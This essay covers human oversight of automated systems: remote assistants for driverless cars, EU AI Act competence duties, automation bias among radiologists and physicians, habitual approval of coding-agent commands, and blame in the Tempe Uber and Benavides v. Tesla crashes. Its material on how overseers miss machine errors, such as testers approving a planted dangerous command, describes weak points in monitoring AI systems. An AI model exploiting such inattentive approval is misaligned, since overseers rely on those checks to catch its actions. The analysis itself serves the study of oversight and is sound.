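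The argument is also weaker for remote assistants than for safety drivers. A safety driver may wait weeks for a dangerous error, but an assistant who answers 100 requests a shift would answer 3,000 in 30 shifts. An employer can check a sample of those answers and estimate the assistant's ordinary error rate fairly precisely. Waymo measures how often its assistants are correct and how long they take, and May Mobility keeps a database for the purpose. Most requests are probably routine, though, and accuracy in deciding whether a back seat is clean may be a poor guide to how someone will handle a stopped school bus.

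Simulators let an examiner present a situation that an employee might not meet in ten years of work. Waymo trains agents with recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns poorly handled cases into simulations. A simulator can test whether candidates know how to respond to a rare event, but not whether they would notice one after three quiet hours, because they know during the test that something will happen.

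An employer can partly avoid this by inserting staged events into normal shifts without warning. Airport security staff already see images of fictional weapons among the real bags on their X-ray screens. A remote assistant who got two staged requests in each of 220 shifts a year would complete 440 trials a year, at all hours. If they made no mistakes, about eight months of trials would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% would take nearly seven years, by which time the vehicles, the tools and the person would have changed. The method also doesn't suit safety drivers, because nobody should make a car swerve in real traffic to test whether the driver is paying attention.

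Pilots and nuclear reactor operators face rare events too, and both professions depend on certification, but licences are only one of their safeguards. In the United States, reactor operators take an operating test every year, work in crews and have legal limits on their hours. Airline pilots also have regular simulator checks, fly with a colleague and have limits on duty time. These measures address problems that a single test misses. Duty limits, for example, remove some of the hours when lapses are most likely.

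The comparison supports certificates as part of such an arrangement, but not on their own. Even in aviation, the experienced pilots in Casner's study had lost some navigation and diagnostic skills despite recurrent training. Remote assistance programmes have some of the same features, including supervisors on site, colleagues nearby and scheduled breaks. A lone safety driver has the least support and the hardest monitoring task, so a certificate is weaker evidence about that person than about anyone else with a similar qualification.

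### Certifying the whole operation

A regulator can also assess whether the operation is safe when people make mistakes, rather than whether each person is reliable. This is easier to show statistically, because a company can pool its results. If 100 agents each deal correctly with 30 staged events in a year, the company has 3,000 faultless trials, which is enough to show that the average failure rate on such events is below 0.1%. One poor agent could go unnoticed in the average, but the company could look for that person separately.

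Several legal schemes already work partly in this way. A Californian company must describe in its application how its vehicles signal for help, the average and longest delays, and how it trains remote staff. European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the assessment to cover the remote operator's mistakes, misunderstandings and absence. Britain's operator licence will make one company responsible for the whole service.

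Waymo went further than the law requires in 2025, when the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its sites. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an earlier AVSC guide to remote assistance. The audit is better evidence than the company's own word, and it covers training, daily work and cybersecurity. However, conformity with the guide does not establish a failure rate.

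The strongest case for certifying the operation is that the vehicle can correct a person's mistakes. All seven companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. If an assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100 requests and the vehicle rejects 99% of it, one request in 10,000 leads to a dangerous action. No practical test could establish that an assistant's own failure rate is that low, but with the vehicle's check it doesn't need to be.

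The multiplication is valid only if the vehicle is as good at rejecting bad advice in difficult situations as in easy ones. Vehicles usually request help when they cannot reliably interpret a scene, which is also when they are least able to detect bad advice. If the vehicle rejected only half of the dangerous advice in such cases, one request in 200 would end badly. The school bus incident was a failure of this kind, because the assistant gave wrong advice and the car followed it.

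The wrong answer about the school bus does not show how often remote assistants make mistakes. To work out a rate, a regulator would need to know how many requests the assistants answered and how many answers were wrong. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles, and several said the information was commercially confidential. May Mobility added that the figures could mislead because companies count sessions differently. That is a good reason for a regulator to define a standard count, and confidential reporting would protect the companies' trade secrets.

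## Competence rules for people who oversee AI decisions

Many people outside transport do a job like a remote assistant's, reviewing a machine's answer to a case on a screen and accepting or changing it. A benefits official checks claims that software has flagged as suspicious, and a radiologist reads scans on which software has marked a possible tumour. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets competence rules for this work. Most of the rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Union regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-approval law.

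### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that developed a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both have duties that affect the overseer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set new start dates for most of these duties.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
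| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff in developing AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to suitable people | The same dates as Article 14 |

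The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
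- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose an overseer who has "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A benefits official who finds a mistake but needs her manager's permission to correct it probably lacks the necessary authority. Support could include enough time for each case, but the article does not mention time.

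Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. If each person misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter will get past both. The share will be higher if they tend to make the same mistakes, which they may well do because both see the same suggestion from the same system.

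The 2026 amendments postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement bodies. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment system indefinitely without either duty applying.

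### What the Act leaves undefined

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The think tank interface pointed out that the Act did not define "sufficient" and that the European Commission had chosen not to specify it further. The Commission's 2025 Q&A, *AI Literacy*, warned that having staff read a system's instructions might not be enough. But the Commission required no certificate and accepted an internal record of training, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*.

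Since July 2026, organisations have only had to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators made the change partly because they thought the old duty too burdensome for small businesses. The change is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it leaves Article 26 as the only real competence requirement for individuals who oversee high-risk systems.

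The Act sets no test, pass mark, minimum training or retraining interval, and it doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. Each deployer decides what competence is necessary. Some flexibility is sensible, since a radiologist and a recruiter need different knowledge, and a short test could not prove that either was reliable. But the Act could have required deployers to measure how often their overseers catch errors. Deployers must already keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these might show how often people changed its output. The Commission must write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could add some of the missing detail.

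The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot see whether somebody is "aware" of a tendency in their own thinking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act places too much responsibility on providers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Providers can add a warning to the screen, but they do not control how many cases the deployer requires an official to finish each day.

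### How the task differs from driving

A benefits official's task is easier than that of a BMW iX3 driver in some respects, because she knows when each decision needs her attention and can usually leave a difficult claim until the afternoon. However, a driver can see a barrier, while a wrongly flagged claim may look just like a correctly flagged one. The driver also finds out about a mistake quickly, whereas the official may never learn that she rejected an honest claimant.

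A heavy caseload can also leave too little time for each case. Suppose the official has to decide 160 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each. If a thorough check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 claims, or 30% of them. Unless she can tell which claims need checking, she will miss at least 70% of the system's errors on average. More training would help only if it made her checks faster or helped her choose which claims to check.

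An accurate system makes checking seem less worthwhile, and an overseer can even make its results worse. Let e be the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, her review reduces the error rate to 5.9%. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, her review raises the error rate to about 1.2%. Her review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 2%, so a software update that brings the rate below that level could make a useful overseer harmful. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and an agency may accept several needless corrections to prevent one family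 from losing its income.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Studies of radiologists offer some of the clearest evidence on whether expertise protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

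| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The two columns compare results for right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Part of the difference between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists.

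Sánchez also points out that the error rate was far higher than in real systems and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The size of the effect in a clinic is therefore unknown. It could be smaller, because radiologists take more care with real patients, or larger, because a system that is nearly always right gives them less reason to doubt it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports more encouraging results about expertise. Nine people read brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. When it did, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings instead of 63%, and moderately experienced readers did so in 47% instead of 60%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group produced only 30 readings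 in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

Experts may find it harder to catch what the software leaves out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cases the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

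**Training in AI.** Teaching people about the limits of AI does not always protect them from its errors, though Article 14 emphasizes awareness, apparently on the assumption that such training helps. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases with a language model. The researchers randomly chose some of the physicians to receive serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it, even though 20 hours is far more instruction than most office workers are likely to get.

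In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that is generally true, a course on how machines fail would miss part of the problem, because it wouldn't cover how people use any advice they cannot easily check.

Overseers can also fail to benefit from good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little, though some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Sánchez suggests that people work better with AI when they can easily check its output, as they can with a mark on a scan. Checking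 a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This would explain the physicians' small gain, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Unaided performance after using AI

An overseer can catch a machine's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether doctors keep this ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

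The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of six patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The result fits research on unused skills in aviation, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients examined without AI after the centres got the software may have differed from those examined before. Seasonal changes are another possible explanation. The study also covers only the first three months after the software was introduced, so it does not show whether the decline lasts or whether doctors recover after some time without AI. A longer trial that randomly assigned some doctors to regular unaided practice could settle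 these questions.

A hospital where AI is always available may gain overall even if its doctors' unaided skill declines. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The hospital would still need to know how its doctors perform when the software fails, and Sánchez proposes checking their unaided performance periodically. Article 26 would allow a deployer to do this but does not mention it.

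### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a person may have to approve some of them. For example, a programmer using a coding agent to fix a fault may have to approve a command or a change to a file. Careless approval can have serious effects, because a single command can delete data. Coding agents are not usually high-risk systems under the AI Act, so a company that uses them generally has only the literacy duty.

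People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results in February 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without individual approvals about 20% of the time, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupted it when something seemed unusual.

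These users appear to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. That could use their attention more efficiently, since most steps are harmless, but it also makes their job more like a Level 2 driver's. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who use an agent 750 times may also have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, notes that the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have been changing a setting they disliked.

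Individual approvals offer little protection if people give them by habit. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

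The testers were not working on their own projects, and users might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most approvals with an automated check. Still, the testers missed a rare event among many routine ones, much as people in the flight simulation missed a single automation failure. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A plan gives them something to evaluate, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error.

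In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they oversee coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. People can therefore review an agent's finished work carefully but pay little attention to the actions they approve while it works.

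Knowing about the risks did not by itself seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for frequency and length of use. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These findings are self-reported, the sample does not represent all developers, and the survey cannot show cause and effect.

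Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands. Careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs. Overseers may also do better when they have something specific to examine. If so, clearly showing what a command will change could help more than further training about risk.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

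Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. When many people consider an algorithm too unreliable or unfair to make decisions alone, a government may answer them by promising that an official will review each result. If officials cannot catch the errors, the rule makes a flawed system seem acceptable without making it safe. The agency can then blame the official when something goes wrong, which critics call using a person as a moral crumple zone. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, made a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

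Even an expert who examined every case would miss some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not work out how the model performed overall. Another American system chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the system overlooked many Black patients who needed help. A nurse checking one patient's score could not have discovered this.

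Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public would review and approve it democratically. This could have exposed the sepsis model's poor performance before doctors relied on it. It would not by itself catch a wrong decision about one unusual patient, so someone would still have to deal with individual errors.

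Defenders of oversight reply that trained people with time and authority do catch errors. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study did, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. A much larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, and healthy women were equally likely to be cleared. However, MASAI tested radiologists and AI together, and its results do not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

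Both sides can be right, because oversight depends on whether the person can judge the case independently. A radiologist can examine the part of the scan that the software marked and decide for herself. A benefits official who sees only a risk score of 83 has nothing to compare it with, even if she has a week to decide and full authority to reject it. Article 14 of the AI Act offers some protection by requiring providers to help overseers interpret the output. But Green's objection still applies to any deployer that appoints an overseer without finding out how many errors that person catches. The Swedish researchers tested their system and its overseers together before drawing conclusions about safety, but the Act does not expressly require deployers to do the same.

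## Accountability when the required vigilance cannot be sustained

A supervisor who misses a machine's failure may have to answer to a prosecutor, a civil court and an accident investigator. The prosecutor decides whether to seek punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The civil court decides who pays for the harm, and can order a company to pay without finding that anybody deserves punishment. The investigator wants to know what happened and how to stop it happening again. If a car's brakes fail because of a hidden factory defect, the driver has committed no crime, but the manufacturer may owe compensation to the people she hits, and should explain the defect and repair the other cars that have it.

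### The argument from inability

The research on vigilance suggests a defence for supervisors who fail to notice something:

1. A person is blameworthy for a failure only if she could reasonably have avoided it.
2. Some supervising tasks demand more attention than people can sustain.
3. Therefore, people are not blameworthy for failures of attention in those tasks.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Suppose a safety driver has a 1% chance of a serious lapse in any given minute. Over two hours, the chance of at least one lapse is

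1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

and over an eight-hour shift it is more than 99%. She is almost certain to lapse at some point, but it doesn't follow that she could not have avoided a particular lapse in the third minute. She may have been looking at a phone.

A 99% chance of paying attention in that minute also does not prove that she could have avoided the lapse. If her mind wandered despite a real effort to watch, she did not choose the moment and may have been unable to prevent it. A more defensible conclusion is that supervisors are not blameworthy for lapses that no reasonable effort would have prevented. This still protects some supervisors from blame, but each case depends on what the supervisor was doing.

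### Negligence and earlier choices

Many philosophers accept some version of the first premise, but civil courts often hold people liable for failures they could not have avoided. The courts judge negligence by an objective standard, comparing the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the man who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although no learner could meet it. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that a learner might not be morally at fault, but thought she should bear the legal liability because she was insured.

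That reasoning concerns who should pay, so it does not affect the premise about blame. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a stricter test for criminal punishment. Under his test, a court should ask whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether she could have taken them given her own capacities. If she could not, Hart thought it unfair to punish her for negligence.

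Even the objective standard leaves some room for the argument from inability. It excludes personal excuses, such as inexperience, but everyone's attention declines during a long watch, including a reasonable person's. In practice, courts make little allowance for this. Mark Grady, an American legal scholar, has argued that they expect people to take precautions such as checking a mirror almost without fail, although careful people sometimes forget.

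Another reply is that a person who could not avoid a failure when it happened may have caused her own inability. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame her for drinking before she drove. Philosophers call this tracing because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. A supervisor makes at least two such choices, one when she accepts the task and another when she picks up a phone while supervising.

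Tracing works well for the phone, since every driver knows that it takes her eyes off the road, but less well for accepting the job. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often cannot foresee where an earlier choice will lead. A new safety driver may never have heard of the vigilance decrement, and her employer has presumably told her that a trained person can do the work. If she was careless to accept the job, the company was more careless to offer it, because it designed the task and could have read the research.

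A private motorist has more freedom than an employee because she can switch the system off when her attention flags, losing only some comfort. But she has to notice that her attention is flagging, and a manufacturer that advertises the system as relaxing gives her little reason to check.

### Unavoidable lapses and chosen distractions

The vigilance experiments support the second premise for jobs that involve watching a reliable machine for a long time. But most of them involved people who were trying to watch, so they do not show that anyone is unable to leave a phone in a bag. Several cases fall between letting one's mind wander unintentionally and choosing to watch a television programme.

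| What the safety driver does | What she could have done instead | How much she is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Her mind wanders for two seconds while she looks at the road | Probably nothing at that moment | Not at all |
| She briefly falls asleep after her employer refuses her a break | Stop the car and refuse to continue | A little, and the employer more |
| She reads a message from her employer on a work phone | Wait until the car has stopped | Partly, with the employer |
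| She watches a television programme | Put the phone away | Mostly |

Boredom makes the last two more likely, and so does familiarity, as the month-long study of Pilot Assist suggested. A court could reasonably reduce a sentence because a dull task made the phone tempting, but a person can still resist that temptation, at least for the length of a test drive.

### The Tempe crash

Rafaela Vasquez was working alone as a safety driver for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Her modified Volvo was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

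The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
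| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Full braking by this point would still stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
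| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left |

The car never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions. Uber had designed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to give the safety driver time to take over. If braking could then make a collision less severe but not prevent it, the system would not brake fully.

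Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car could not prioritise conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Vasquez, the driver, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to the investigators, her personal phone was at the bottom of the console and streamed a television programme throughout the trip. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. That would probably have been enough, since safety drivers in the Californian road tests took over in little more than a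 second on average.

The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly in such a situation. The article classifies the car as Level 3, and the question would matter more if she had been a Level 3 user. But her job was to watch the road, and someone doing that would not have needed to respond instantly.

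The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Its investigators called the 26.5-second glance deliberate, but also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be true, since looking away feels safe when a car has completed the route many times, but the person still chooses to do it.

Better training would probably not have helped. Vasquez had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in late 2017. The investigators ruled out her licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

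About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, but the remaining driver had to look away from the road to use it. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage. The company recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. It had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

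The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, to decide whether to charge the company. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". This is close to Hart's second question, since Vasquez could have avoided the crash only if Herzberg was visible in time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

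Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, negligent homicide involves failing to perceive a serious risk, whereas endangerment involves consciously disregarding one. The plea therefore fits a driver who chose to be distracted better than one whose attention lapsed involuntarily, though defendants also plead guilty to avoid a worse result at trial.

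Because there was no trial, no jury decided which phone the operator was looking at. Her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber would share more of the blame for the distraction itself. But she had told investigators that she was using the tablet, and the tablet's data did not support this.

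The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", but Uber also asked her to note unusual events and keep her hands and foot near the controls. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone. That is a good argument against the company, which employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe and could expect some of them to miss something, but it is a poor defence for Vasquez. Uber's staffing did not make it inevitable that she would look down for five seconds as Herzberg crossed. According to the investigators, she could have avoided the failure, so inability does not excuse her.

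### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

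*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with only a visual alert. McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds.

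McGee understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he had to respond to stop signs, but he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

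Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed two of the claims but let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings.

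**The verdict.** In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reported that this was the first time Tesla had been held partly liable for misuse of Autopilot. The jury valued the harm at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for serious misconduct. Tesla therefore owed

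33% × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $242.6 million

McGee, the driver, received 67% of the blame but was not a defendant and would not pay his share, about $86 million, The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The victims had already settled a separate case against him, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla alone therefore had to pay the judgment.

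Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reported. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million in total. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

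The plaintiffs said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by other business groups, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It argues that manufacturers will abandon useful technology if including one safety feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

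The brief is more convincing about braking than about the other two features. General Motors had sold Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera since 2017 and allowed it only on mapped highways. Tesla told drivers in its own manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. Causation is harder to settle, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

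The argument from inability excuses neither McGee nor Vasquez. McGee chose to reach for the phone while pressing the accelerator, and he could have slowed down first. He cannot plead ignorance either, because the car had switched Autopilot off 23 times for his inattention. Those shutoffs also count against Tesla, which recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. A driver's misuse can be both blameworthy and predictable, so proving that McGee was careless did not clear Tesla.

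### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in a 2019 article that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", protecting the system and its makers by absorbing the blame when it fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had disconnected suddenly and left them with confusing information.

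The Tempe prosecution seems to fit Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone, because investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber but prosecutors charged only her. However, people who absorb blame sometimes deserve it, so the label applies only if Vasquez received more blame than her conduct deserved. Elish's concept does not include a way to measure that. It is most useful as a prompt to investigate everyone who shaped the task. Polk's letter would have been more reassuring if it had included an explanation of why removing the second driver and neglecting the camera footage were not criminal.

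In Benavides, the jury ordered Tesla to pay damages even though it assigned 67% of the fault to the driver. Tesla had long blamed drivers for such crashes, but this time the person suing was not the driver. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most American states. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so their families could recover nothing if juries divided the fault in a similar way.

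### Responsibility gaps

Elish worried that blame would fall on the wrong person, whereas the philosopher Andreas Matthias had warned in 2004 that it might fall on nobody. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer cannot fully predict what it will do and its operator cannot control it, so neither can fairly be held responsible for the results. He called this a responsibility gap.

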